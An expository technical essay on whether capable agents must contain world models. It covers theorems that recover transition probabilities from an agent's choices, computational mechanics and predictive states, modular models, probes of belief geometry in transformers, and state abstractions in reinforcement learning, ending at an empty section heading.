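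John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, proposed a repair in 2021. His regulator sees only evidence about the system and must store a summary of that evidence before learning which task it will face. Suppose one body of evidence implies a 60% chance of rain and another a 70% chance. If the only task is to decide whether to carry an umbrella, which is worth doing whenever rain is more likely than not, the regulator can store the same summary in both cases. If it might also have to decide whether to cancel a picnic, which is worth doing only when the chance of rain exceeds 65%, it needs different summaries. When the possible tasks are varied enough that any two different beliefs call for different actions in at least one task, an optimal regulator must store enough to determine its whole belief state. The repair works because it requires competence at many tasks, as the more recent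 theorems also do.

### Control with and without a model

The model is easier to recognise in control theory's internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. If a controller is to hold some quantity exactly at its target despite a persistent disturbance, and keep doing so when the details of the system change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

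Suppose a room loses 1 °C per step, and at each step a controller makes the heater add half of the current shortfall from the target temperature. The heater balances the loss only when the shortfall is 2 °C, so the room settles 2 °C below the target. Let the controller also store a number $z$, which grows at each step by a quarter of the shortfall, and let the heater add half of the shortfall plus $z$. The shortfall then settles at 0 and $z$ settles at 1, the rate of heat loss. When the shortfall is 0, $z$ stays constant, just as the heat loss does. If the heat loss rose and fell daily, the controller would need an internal oscillation with a 24-hour period to keep the shortfall at 0.

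The copy describes only the disturbance, and a controller needs it only for exact control. A household thermostat that keeps the room within a degree or two can work without such a copy.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against models more generally in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). As Richens and colleagues summarise his view, the world is its own best model, and all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without explicit representations. A robot that senses obstacles and steers away from them does not need a map, because it can always look again. This also avoids the errors of an outdated map, which is a significant advantage for an agent whose map could only be partial.

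The service-station agent in the simulations by Dong and colleagues partly supports Brooks's view. It improved by learning how valuable each action was, without predicting the next customer. But it had only one objective, and an agent can do well at a fixed objective while knowing little about its environment. Many larger systems trained without an explicit model can perform a wide range of tasks, and there is growing evidence that some contain implicit models. The most direct test of Brooks's view is therefore whether an agent could be competent at many different goals without a model.

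### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, it could not. Their environment is a Markov decision process without rewards, with finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the current state. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The unknown quantities are the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

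A goal can require a particular state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Several such requirements in a fixed order form a sequential goal, and the number of requirements is its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot can succeed either by carrying out the steps of a repair or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses an action based on the goal and the history so far. Its failure rate is at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 25% succeeds at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

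The proof is a procedure for working out the transition probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose a button sometimes opens a door, and an observer wants to learn how often. The observer gives the agent a goal that requires it to press the button 10 times, going back to the button after each press. The agent succeeds if it starts with a designated action $a$ and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it starts with another action $b$ and the door opens more than $k$ times. Its first action commits it to one of these bets. The goal has no deadline and the agent can always get back to the button, so its chance of success depends only on how often the door opens.

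If the true probability is 0.3, then in ten tries the door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than $k$" when $k$ is 0, 1 or 2, and switches to "at most $k$" when $k$ is 3. An observer who asks the agent about each $k$ sees the switch and estimates the probability as 3/10, without watching the door. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two bets have similar chances of winning. An agent with a failure rate of 20% can choose the worse bet only if that bet's chance of winning is at least 80% of the better one's.

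A bet with $N$ trials has depth $2N+1$. Let $p$ be the true probability of the transition and $\hat p$ the observer's estimate. If the agent is competent up to depth $n$, then

$$|\hat p-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of zero and a depth of 51, which allows 25 trials, the expression under the root is $0.5/50 = 0.01$, so the error is at most 0.1. This general bound is loose for a perfect agent, which switches at the median number of successes. The median is within 1 of the mean, so the error is at most $1/25 = 0.04$.

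Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. If the agent may fail at up to 90% of the maximum rate the definition allows ($\delta = 0.9$), the bound rises to about 0.32 at depth 51 but falls back to 0.1 at depth 501. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error at depth 51 can be as large as 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense and still treat some unlikely transitions as impossible.

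The result does not extend to myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next state. Richens and colleagues show that even an optimal myopic policy places no bound on any transition probability, because in an environment where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. At most, such a policy shows that one action is at least as likely as another to produce some result.

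This method avoids the problem with the rock because the same procedure works for every sufficiently competent agent in every environment of this type, so the observer does not fit a new map to each agent. Classical representation theorems, such as Savage's, are more permissive because they attribute beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to attribute a specific world model even to a policy that acts at random. Their own theorem requires the agent to succeed in the real environment, so the recovered probabilities are approximately the true ones.

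They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most 5 possible results per action. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with 10 agents for each amount of experience. With bets of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. For the most experienced agents, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, but was still 0.031 at depth 600. The remaining error probably reflects the agents' mistakes about the environment, which longer bets cannot correct.

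The procedure worked even though every group of agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so it can work under weaker conditions than the proof requires. But the agents were all built to learn a transition model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

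### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes a deterministic agent that can see everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, his proof requires a failure rate below 1/2. An agent that answers every bet by flipping a fair coin succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent, but an observer learns nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the observer looks for the point at which the agent becomes more likely to choose one alternative than the other. The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. For example, with 25 trials, a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of zero, the bound is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

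Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for deterministic agents. His bets have only two alternatives, such as one success or a run of failures, while the original bets have a huge number, one for each order in which successes and failures could occur. If the true probability of success is 0.2, a perfect agent prefers seven failures in a row (probability 0.21) to one success, but prefers one success to eight failures in a row (probability 0.17). From these two choices, we can infer that the probability of success is between about 0.188 and 0.204.

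In the extension to hidden states, an agent must know the transition probabilities to be competent even if all states look the same to it, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. The agent can therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. It uses its knowledge only to choose its first action. After that, it can carry out the bet by moving at random, since without a deadline it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action often enough. Cifuentes observes that the result may fail if slow success counts for less, and that it does fail if the goals refer only to observations. An agent that always sees the same thing can be optimal at goals about what it sees without knowing anything about the hidden states.

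For an agent inside a large world, goals about observations are the more natural choice. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses them and replaces the limit on the worst failure with a limit on average regret. His agent bets on tests, each of which specifies a series of actions and asks whether a certain event will appear in the resulting observations. If the event has a probability of 0.8, betting on it succeeds 80% of the time and betting against it 20%. An agent that makes the wrong bet a fraction $w$ of the time therefore has a relative regret of

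$$\frac{0.8-(0.8-0.6w)}{0.8} = 0.75w$$

An agent with an average regret of 3% on such tests makes the wrong bet 4% of the time. When an event has a probability close to 1/2, wrong bets add little regret, so low regret is weak evidence that the agent can predict the event.

In fully observed environments, low average regret still lets an observer approximately recover the transition probabilities. But unlike in the theorem by Richens and colleagues, longer bets cannot reduce the bound on the average error to zero, because an agent with low average regret may be completely wrong about a small share of transitions.

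With hidden states, simple bets of this type are not enough to recover the probabilities. They reveal only whether an event is more or less likely than not, so an agent facing a probability of 0.6 bets the same way as one facing 0.9. Nayebi proves that whole environments can differ like this without any simple bet revealing it. His solution is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the event to a lottery with a 55% chance but not to one with a 65% chance, its estimate lies between those values. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

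$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 1% raises this bound to 0.15. The recovered probabilities describe the agent's predictive state, the set of predictions its history supports.

Even a perfect set of transition probabilities omits some causal knowledge. If half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may have no effect, or it may help some patients and harm others. The probabilities are the same in both cases. Nayebi proves that competence at his bets cannot, in general, settle such counterfactual questions. Richens and colleagues add that two features of a state may change together without the transition probabilities showing which causes the other. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that an agent that meets a stronger requirement, adapting to a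 wide range of changes in the environment, must have learned an approximate causal model.

### What competence requires of memory

If the current observation does not reveal everything relevant, an agent has to remember something. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a probability of 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. An agent with the same memory after both histories has to bet the same way after both. If it bets on the event with probability $q$, its regret is $0.75(1-q)$ after the first history and $0.75q$ after the second, so the average is 0.375 whatever $q$ is. Nayebi generalises this calculation to show that an agent with low regret must have different memories for histories that call for opposite, confident bets, at least for most of the histories and tests on which it is evaluated.

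Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for an agent that may be in any of several versions of an environment and isn't told which. Suppose two versions require different actions in the same state, every near-optimal agent is likely to pass through that state, and the wrong action there substantially hurts performance. If an agent is close enough to optimal in both versions, its distribution of memories in that state must differ between them. If it takes the wrong action there at most 10% of the time in each version, an observer who sees its memory can identify the version with at least 90% accuracy.

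Such an agent must remember which version it is in, but need not remember how that version works. Yamin and colleagues obtain a model of the transitions only by also assuming that the memory contains enough information to predict the value of each action for a set of additional goals. They choose these goals so that the values are expected values of functions of the next state. The assumption therefore already provides much of the predictive information that the theorem recovers.

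The experiment uses a corridor that ends in a fork, with the goal at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half of the episodes, the controls for up and down are swapped. A neural network without memory reached the goal in 19% of episodes, and one given its last few states and actions reached it in 88%. Two recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, reached it in 75% and 78%. A memoryless network whose input included whether the controls were swapped always reached the goal.

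On the first visit to the fork, probes could not identify the version from any agent's internal state, because the corridor is the same in every version. On later visits, after the agent had tried an arm, the probes were 97% to 100% accurate for agents with memory and no better than chance for the memoryless one. A decoder trained on the internal state of one recurrent network mispredicted the next state at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common next state.

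These results illustrate the theorem well but do not test it cleanly. Memory cannot differ between versions on the first visit, so no agent without the label can be near-optimal in both versions, as the theorem requires. The memoryless network also did far worse than the 50% it could have achieved by always picking the same direction, so much of its failure comes from unstable training. A recurrent network that received the label succeeded only 78% of the time, which suggests that training also held back the agents with memory.

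### Whether the agent uses what an observer can recover

The theorems establish that a sufficiently competent agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. Their environment with 20 states and 5 actions, for example, has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. With 25 trials, each combination needs 25 either-or answers, so a lookup table of 50,000 bits could hold the correct answer to every bet. An observer could reconstruct the transition probabilities from this table, although the table does not predict anything.

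A bounded agent would have a reason to compress the table. For each transition, the answers switch only once as $k$ increases, so the agent could store just the switching point. The resulting 2,000 numbers are the transition probabilities, rounded. For this set of bets, then, storing the right answers compactly means storing a model. The reason to compress is stronger for agents that can handle all goals up to a given depth. Cifuentes calculates that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table of separate answers soon becomes too large to store, and the agent has to compute its answers from something smaller. It may still use shortcuts that never represent the transition probabilities separately.

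Researchers can test whether an agent uses a model by changing the part of its internal state that seems to represent some feature of the world and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. This test gives stronger evidence than decoding alone. Richens and colleagues warn that using it to prove that the agent has a model can be circular, since an agent that responds appropriately to every such change must already have a causal model. But if an observer has already recovered a prediction from the agent's choices, the test can still help to show which internal states produce it.

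### Competence in a world too large to master

A more serious difficulty for embedded agents is that the theorem by Richens and colleagues assumes competence throughout a finite environment. An environment with 100 on-off features has about $10^{30}$ states, and its transition table has about $10^{60}$ entries for each action. If the features change independently, about 200 numbers per action describe the whole table, and a small agent could be competent everywhere. Without such regularity, a small agent cannot hold the information that the theorem requires, so the theorem implies that it cannot be competent at all the goals. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that training an agent to generalise widely in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it.

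The proof does give a more local result, because it recovers one transition at a time. An agent that is competent only at bets about the button must know how often the button works, but it needn't know anything about the rest of the building. The agent must also be able to return to the button, which in the real world may be impossible after an accident or once it runs out of fuel.

The theorem is also hard to apply to an agent inside the world it models, because the bets require the agent to return to exactly the same state many times. If the state includes everything in the world, it includes the agent's memory, so an agent that remembers its first press is no longer in the same state when it presses again. The theorem can apply to such an agent only if the states are coarse descriptions, such as "standing at the button", that omit most of the world and most of the agent. The transition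 probabilities between these descriptions must also be stable enough to predict what happens next.

Nayebi's results fit an embedded agent better, since they concern predictions of observations and allow the agent to be incompetent at some of them. But they guarantee only that the agent represents the distinctions its tasks test. If no task depends on whether it rained last year, an agent can forget that year's weather and still have no regret. How much an agent must model to be competent therefore depends on how varied its tasks are. The most demanding case is an agent that might have to predict anything it could observe, after any series of actions.

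## The smallest model that loses no predictions

Even an agent that might have to predict anything it could observe can forget most of its past. Someone betting on a coin known to be fair, for example, needs no record of earlier flips. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that James Crutchfield and Karl Young began to develop in 1989, makes this precise. An agent can treat two histories as the same without making any prediction worse if and only if they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

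### Predictive states

Consider first a process that the agent only watches. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent if, for every possible future,

$$P(\text{future}\mid h) = P(\text{future}\mid h')$$

A predictive state is a class of equivalent histories. The literature usually says "causal state", although the definition involves only probabilities.

Suppose a lamp flashes green or red, starting with green, and red flashes always come in pairs. After a green flash or a complete pair, the lamp is equally likely to flash green or to start a new pair. There are infinitely many histories but only two predictive states, distinguished by whether the number of reds since the last green is even or odd. An agent that stores this one bit predicts as well as possible. Storing the last ten flashes instead sometimes leads to worse predictions, because after ten reds the agent cannot tell whether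 the latest pair is complete.

No memory smaller than the predictive state $S$ can predict as well. Suppose an agent stores a summary $Z$ of its history and loses no predictions, which makes $Z$ a sufficient statistic for the future. If two histories have the same summary, the agent makes the same predictions after both. Those predictions are correct, so the histories are equivalent. The summary therefore determines $S$, which implies $H(Z) \ge H(S)$. The inequality is strict if $Z$ also distinguishes between equivalent histories that occur with positive probability.

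The agent can also update its predictive state without going back to the history. Equivalent histories give the same probability to every sequence of future observations, so they remain equivalent when the same observation is added to both. The current predictive state and the next observation therefore determine the next predictive state. These transitions and their probabilities form the ε-machine. When the lamp's ε-machine is in the "even" state, it either produces green and stays there or produces red and moves to "odd", with equal probability. When it is in the "odd" state, it always produces red and returns to "even".

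When the agent also acts, two histories are equivalent only if they give the same probabilities for future observations after every possible sequence of future actions. The corresponding machine is the ε-transducer. A transducer is any machine with a memory state that turns inputs into outputs.

### Belief states and predictive state representations

A belief state is also sufficient for prediction, but it can contain more than prediction requires. Suppose an agent sees the colour of a playing card before someone burns it. If the modeller's hidden state includes the burnt card's colour, the agent's belief state will always include it too, but the predictive state omits it if it makes no difference to later observations. Belief states also depend on which hidden states the modeller assumes, whereas predictive states depend only on the probabilities of observations given actions.

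Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, prove that this difference disappears once one merges the belief states that behave identically. Their result covers every predictive model, meaning one whose state has no information about future observations beyond what the history provides. After merging, all such models of the same actions and observations become the same ε-transducer, so two agents that predict perfectly end up with the same model even if they began with very different hidden variables.

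Michael Littman and Richard Sutton introduced predictive state representations in 2001. These describe a history by the probabilities of tests like those in Nayebi's bets, such as whether a light will come on both times if the agent presses a button twice. The aim is to find a few core tests whose probabilities determine those of all other tests, so a practical representation is a short list of numbers. A list covering every possible test would make the same distinctions as the ε-transducer.

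### The reset-and-hold example

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these ideas with a world that contains one hidden bit. The agent has two actions. "Reset" replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin flip, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent receives a reading of the bit. Suppose 10% of readings are wrong.

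If the agent resets and reads 1, its belief that the bit is 1 is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If it then holds, each further reading of 1 multiplies the odds by 9 and each reading of 0 divides them by 9. After two agreeing readings the odds are 81 to 1, a belief of 0.988, and after three they are 729 to 1, a belief of 0.9986. When the agent's belief is $p$ and it holds again, the probability that it will read 1 is

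$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

Different beliefs give different predictions, so each belief has its own predictive state. The agent can hold any number of times, so the full model of this environment has infinitely many states.

The later states hardly differ in what they predict next. After one, two, three and four agreeing readings, the probability that the next reading will also agree is 0.82, 0.890, 0.8989 and 0.8999. It stays below 0.9, and each agreeing reading shrinks the gap to about a ninth of its size. An agent that stopped counting after three readings and predicted 0.9 would lose only about 0.00001 bits on the next reading.

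The states also differ in how they respond to contrary evidence. Three 0s in a row would return an agent's belief to 0.5 if it had seen three 1s, but would leave it almost certain if it had seen ten. But after three 1s, the chance of three 0s in a row is only about 1 in 500, so a bounded agent could merge most of the states with little loss of predictive accuracy, even though an exact model must keep them all.

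A predictive state representation of the same environment needs only one core test, which is whether the agent will read 1 if it holds. The probability of this test determines the belief, which determines every other prediction, so the infinitely many predictive states are points on a line between 0.1 and 0.9. But storing a point exactly takes unlimited memory, because the agent has to keep the difference between the numbers of 1s and 0s since the last reset, which can grow without limit.

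### Models of the environment, the agent and both together

The ε-transducer above predicts observations from actions. Baltieri and colleagues point out that one can also predict an agent's actions from its observations, or predict the sequence of actions and observations that a particular agent and environment produce together. Each task requires grouping histories differently and has its own smallest model.

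They add a simple controller to the reset-and-hold world. It resets, then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 0, it resets again. If the reading is 1, it holds once more and then resets whatever it reads. A model of this agent needs only three states, one for each position in the routine. The joint behaviour has five predictive states:

| Readings since the last reset | Belief that the bit is 1 | Next action | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
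|---|---|---|---|
| Any that complete the routine | Irrelevant | Reset | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | Hold | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.1 | Hold | 0.18 |
| 1, 1 | 0.988 | Hold | 0.89 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | Hold | 0.5 |

The five-state joint model drops some of the environment model's distinctions but adds others, so it is not just a coarser version of that model. The readings 0, 1 and the readings 1, 0 both lead to a belief of 0.5, so the environment model treats them as equivalent. The joint model separates them because the controller holds after 0, 1 and resets after 1, 0. The readings 1, 1, 1 and the readings 1, 0 lead to different beliefs, but the joint model merges them because the controller resets after both.

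The joint model is finite because the controller never holds more than twice in a row. A small controller doesn't guarantee a finite joint model. A controller that held after every 1 and reset after every 0 would have an even simpler rule, but the joint process would have infinitely many predictive states, one for each possible length of a run of 1s.

Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model, which covers only the actions the agent might take and sends all others to a single failure state. In the example, it has six states, the five in the table plus the failure state. They prove that the joint model always determines the restricted model, which has at most one more state than the joint model.

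A neural network trained on records of this controller could therefore predict them perfectly with five states, without having any information about what would happen after four holds in a row. Its internal state would model the controller and the environment together, and would become unreliable if the controller changed. This is consistent with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which recovers a model of the environment only from agents that can achieve many different goals.

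### Simulating a world and predicting it

A simulation of the reset-and-hold world needs only two states, one for each value of the hidden bit. An agent cannot use these states as its memory because it cannot see which one is current. So the smallest machine that can produce a world's observations may be much smaller than the smallest one that can predict them from the past.

Rosas and colleagues study this difference from the viewpoint of a designer who wants to test an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it. The agent interacts with the simulation only through its actions and observations. If two simulations give the same probabilities of observations for every series of actions, no agent can tell them apart, however intelligent it is. The designer can therefore choose whichever simulation is most convenient.

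Merging states that behave identically, a method known as bisimulation, can shrink a model but does not always produce the smallest one. Suppose a machine prints 0 forever from state A and 1 forever from state B. From state C it prints either digit with equal probability, then moves to A after a 0 and to B after a 1. No two of these states behave identically, so bisimulation keeps all three. But starting in C is equivalent to starting in A or B with equal probability, so a machine that starts in A or B at random needs only those two states.

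Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest ordinary model. The problem becomes solvable for models with finitely many states if the designer allows quasi-probabilities, which add up to 1 but may be negative. The smallest such model is sometimes smaller than any ordinary one, and it gives the right probability for every series of observations. But nobody can select a state with a probability of −0.2, so the designer cannot run the model as a sequence of hidden events or easily interpret its states.

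If the designer wants to know what the agent could learn, the ε-transducer is the better choice, even when it has far more states than the simulation. It contains exactly the predictive information that the agent could extract from its actions and observations.

A designer may also want to run the model backwards from a bad outcome to find what led to it. Rosas and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the current state and the last action determine the probabilities of the previous state, whatever the other actions were. A lamp with buttons for "on", "off" and "random" fails this condition. After someone presses "random", the lamp's earlier state depends on which button they pressed before that. When there are no actions, the designer can always run the model backwards.

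No single model is best for all these purposes. The comparison applies only to models that reproduce the world's probabilities exactly, and Rosas and colleagues leave approximate models to future work.

### Splitting a large model into modules

Even the smallest exact model of a complicated world may be too large to use in one piece. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) studies when a transducer can be split into smaller ones that run side by side or feed into each other. One of its examples is an agent moving around a grid. If the grid is 100 by 100, a single model needs 10,000 states, one for each position, but it can be split into two modules of 100 states each, one tracking the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical.

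The saving is similar for an agent that is unsure where it is. A belief about $d$ possibilities takes $d-1$ numbers, since the probabilities add up to 1. A belief about the whole grid therefore takes 9,999 numbers, while separate beliefs about the two coordinates take 198. In general, for parts with $d_1, \ldots, d_N$ states, the two totals are

$$d_1 d_2\cdots d_N - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad (d_1-1)+\cdots+(d_N-1)$$

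Separate beliefs about each part of the world lose no information as long as the agent's uncertainty about one part is independent of its uncertainty about the others. If a buzzer signals that the agent is somewhere on the grid's diagonal, its two coordinates must be equal, and separate beliefs about each coordinate cannot represent this.

Boyd and colleagues propose two measures for finding a suitable way to divide a model. Intransducibility detects when no machine working forward in time could have generated a set of variables, and it helps to split a model whose hidden variables are available. Acausality serves the same purpose when only the inputs and outputs are known. Their framework excludes feedback, so it cannot separate an agent from an environment that responds to it.

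*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to feedback loops. It proves that any process with two streams of symbols can be represented as two agents responding to each other. If an observer's beliefs about the two agents' hidden states start out independent, they stay independent as long as the observer sees everything the agents exchange. Since such a representation always exists, finding one is no evidence that the process really consists of two agents. The representation saves memory only if its parts are small.

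The smallest model can be larger when the observer sees less. If the observer sees only one agent's symbols, its beliefs about the two agents generally become correlated, so it has to track them jointly. In one family of processes that Ehrlich and colleagues examined, representing the belief takes 8 numbers with full observation and about 22 when one agent's symbols are hidden.

### Predictive states in trained networks

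The theory defines what a perfect predictor must distinguish, but not how a trained predictor will represent those distinctions. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and learns to predict the next one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to those numbers.

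*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reported an early result for a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. A belief about which state the process is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that an ideal observer could reach form a fractal. In a transformer trained on Mess3, the researchers found a projection of its residual stream onto a plane that closely resembled this fractal. Together with work from 2025 that Ehrlich and colleagues cite, this result shows that both transformers and recurrent networks can represent beliefs in this way.

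In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks also divide the world into parts. They ran five small processes at once, three of them Mess3, and combined the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the data marked each token as having five components. A joint belief about all five processes varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in 10 dimensions in total.

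During training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the network's activity fell to about 10. A joint representation would have needed 135, and the four-layer network's residual stream had only 120. But Shai and colleagues found similar results in a network with a residual stream of 480 dimensions, which is large enough for a joint representation, so lack of space does not explain why the networks represented the parts separately.

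In these processes, each part's belief corresponds exactly to the probabilities of its next output. A network could therefore show the right geometry by representing only its next prediction. Predictive states also include distinctions that affect only later outputs, and this experiment could not show whether the network kept them.

Ehrlich and colleagues trained a transformer on two small machines that responded to each other's output. A linear probe recovered the correct beliefs about both machines, explaining at least 99.2% of the variation in those beliefs. To test whether the network used these beliefs, they replaced the part of its activity that represented one machine's state with the belief from a different history. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those an ideal observer would make with the new belief. The network therefore relied on these beliefs, although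 the intervention did not work well for every process they tried.

They also trained networks on groups of two to five machines that passed messages around a ring. With five machines, separate beliefs vary in 40 dimensions and a joint belief in 59,048, although most of the variation lies in far fewer. For groups of three or more, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the network's variation was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs. Capturing 95% of the variation in joint beliefs would have taken 19, 52 and 124 dimensions for three, four and five machines.

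In a further experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues hid one machine's symbols, and the networks used more dimensions, as the theory predicts. The average rose from 16 to 27, with an increase in all ten comparisons. This experiment had fewer possible tokens than hidden states, so the next token's probabilities could not determine the whole belief, which makes it a better test of whether networks track distinctions that matter only later. But both averages were above the predicted 8 and 22, so some of the networks' activity must represent something other than the belief in its most compact form.

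These processes are useful because their creators can calculate the correct beliefs and check whether a network has them. Nobody can do this for the world that a language model's training text describes. Ehrlich and colleagues say that researchers first need methods for finding beliefs without knowing the right answer. A transformer also has less need to compress its history than an agent that must replace its memory at every step, because it can look back at every earlier token in its context. That context was only eight tokens long in the main experiments by Shai and colleagues.

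The bigger difference is that a compact exact model of each of these processes fits easily inside the network. If each part of a world needs two dimensions of its own, a residual stream of 120 numbers has room for 60 parts. If the world had 1,000 parts, the network would have to leave some out, merge some, or store them in overlapping directions, which these dimension counts cannot show.

Another experiment by Shai and colleagues gives the closest evidence about what a network omits. They added dependencies between the parts that made separate beliefs slightly inaccurate. Early in training, the network still used separate beliefs and did not represent the correlations between the parts. It added dimensions for these correlations only gradually, as further training reduced its prediction errors.

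## Which distinctions an agent can drop for a given task

An agent with one task can drop distinctions that a perfect predictor has to keep. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a robot that washes dishes, which needs to know where the dishes are and how dirty they are but can ignore the wallpaper. The robot can treat two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper as a single state. A state abstraction is a rule $\phi$ that sorts detailed states into groups, and the agent acts on the group $\phi(s)$ instead of the state $s$.

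### Bisimulation

The safest groupings preserve everything about the task. In a Markov decision process, let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(u\,|\,s,a)$ the probability that the next state is $u$. According to the definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), a grouping is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $s'$ in the same group satisfy

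$$r(s,a)=r(s',a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{u\in C}P(u\,|\,s,a)=\sum_{u\in C}P(u\,|\,s',a)$$

for every action $a$ and every group $C$. The two states must earn the same reward and have the same chance of moving to each group, but they may lead to different states within that group.

Suppose a courier stands at a door that is open or closed, under a light that is red or green. At each step the courier can try to deliver a parcel or wait. Trying to deliver earns 1 if the door is open and loses 1 if it is closed, while waiting earns nothing. The door stays as it is with probability 0.9, and the light changes at random. The two open-door states have the same rewards and the same 90% chance of leading to an open door. The two closed-door states also have the same rewards as each other and the same 10% chance of leading to an open door. The courier can therefore ignore the light, which leaves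 two states.

Now suppose the door will be open at the next step with probability 0.9 if the light is green and 0.1 if it is red. The two states with an open door still have the same rewards, but they have different chances of leading to an open door. The same is true of the two states with a closed door. Although the light never affects rewards directly, it predicts whether the door will be open, which does affect them, so all four states must stay separate.

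One can find the coarsest bisimulation by grouping states with the same rewards, then repeatedly splitting any group whose members differ in their chances of reaching some group, until no such group remains. In the second version of the example, grouping by reward separates the states by door, and the first split separates them by light.

### Keeping only values or best actions

Even when the light predicts the door, the courier should deliver whenever the door is open and wait whenever it is closed, because neither action affects what happens next. An agent that only needs to know what to do can therefore use a coarser grouping than bisimulation. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman ordered such groupings from finest to coarsest. Most of them depend on action values. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows a given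 policy.

The table uses a summary from Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Planning here means computing the best policy for the grouped model, and Q-learning means estimating action values by trial and error.

| What merged states have in common | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each group (bisimulation) | Optimal | Optimal |
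| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not settle, but still identifies an optimal policy |
| The best action | Can fail | Can fail |

Preserving values doesn't require preserving dynamics. Suppose a scratch card is equally likely to reveal a prize of \$0 or \$10, which the agent collects at the next step, while a voucher lets it collect \$5 at the next step. If the agent only wants the highest average payout, the card and the voucher have the same value, so it can merge them. A bisimulation, which preserves dynamics, must keep them apart because they lead to different prizes.

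The coarsest grouping fails because knowing the best action in each state is not enough to decide which state to enter. Suppose two doors lead to rooms where the best action is to open a chest. One chest contains \$10 and the other \$1, and the door to the \$10 room has a \$1 toll. An agent that merges the two rooms because the same action is best in both will think the doors lead to the same place, so it will avoid the toll and end up with \$1 instead of \$9.

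Walsh and colleagues show how much smaller a model can be, using a grid world in which the agent can also change two extra variables, Color and Counter, but always incurs a penalty for doing so. Color affects only the penalty for changing Color, which is never worth doing. If each variable has 10 values, the full model has 100 states for every position on the grid. Preserving the optimal value of every action requires 10 states per position, one for each value of Color. Preserving only the best action and its value requires one state per position. The coarsest grouping also drops the vertical coordinate, and planning with that grouping gives a worse policy.

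Finding the coarser groupings usually requires the optimal values, which an agent can only compute by solving the task. Walsh and colleagues argue that this can be worth the effort if the agent can reuse the grouping in other tasks. Finding the abstraction that compresses the most is NP-hard, according to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

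### Approximate groupings

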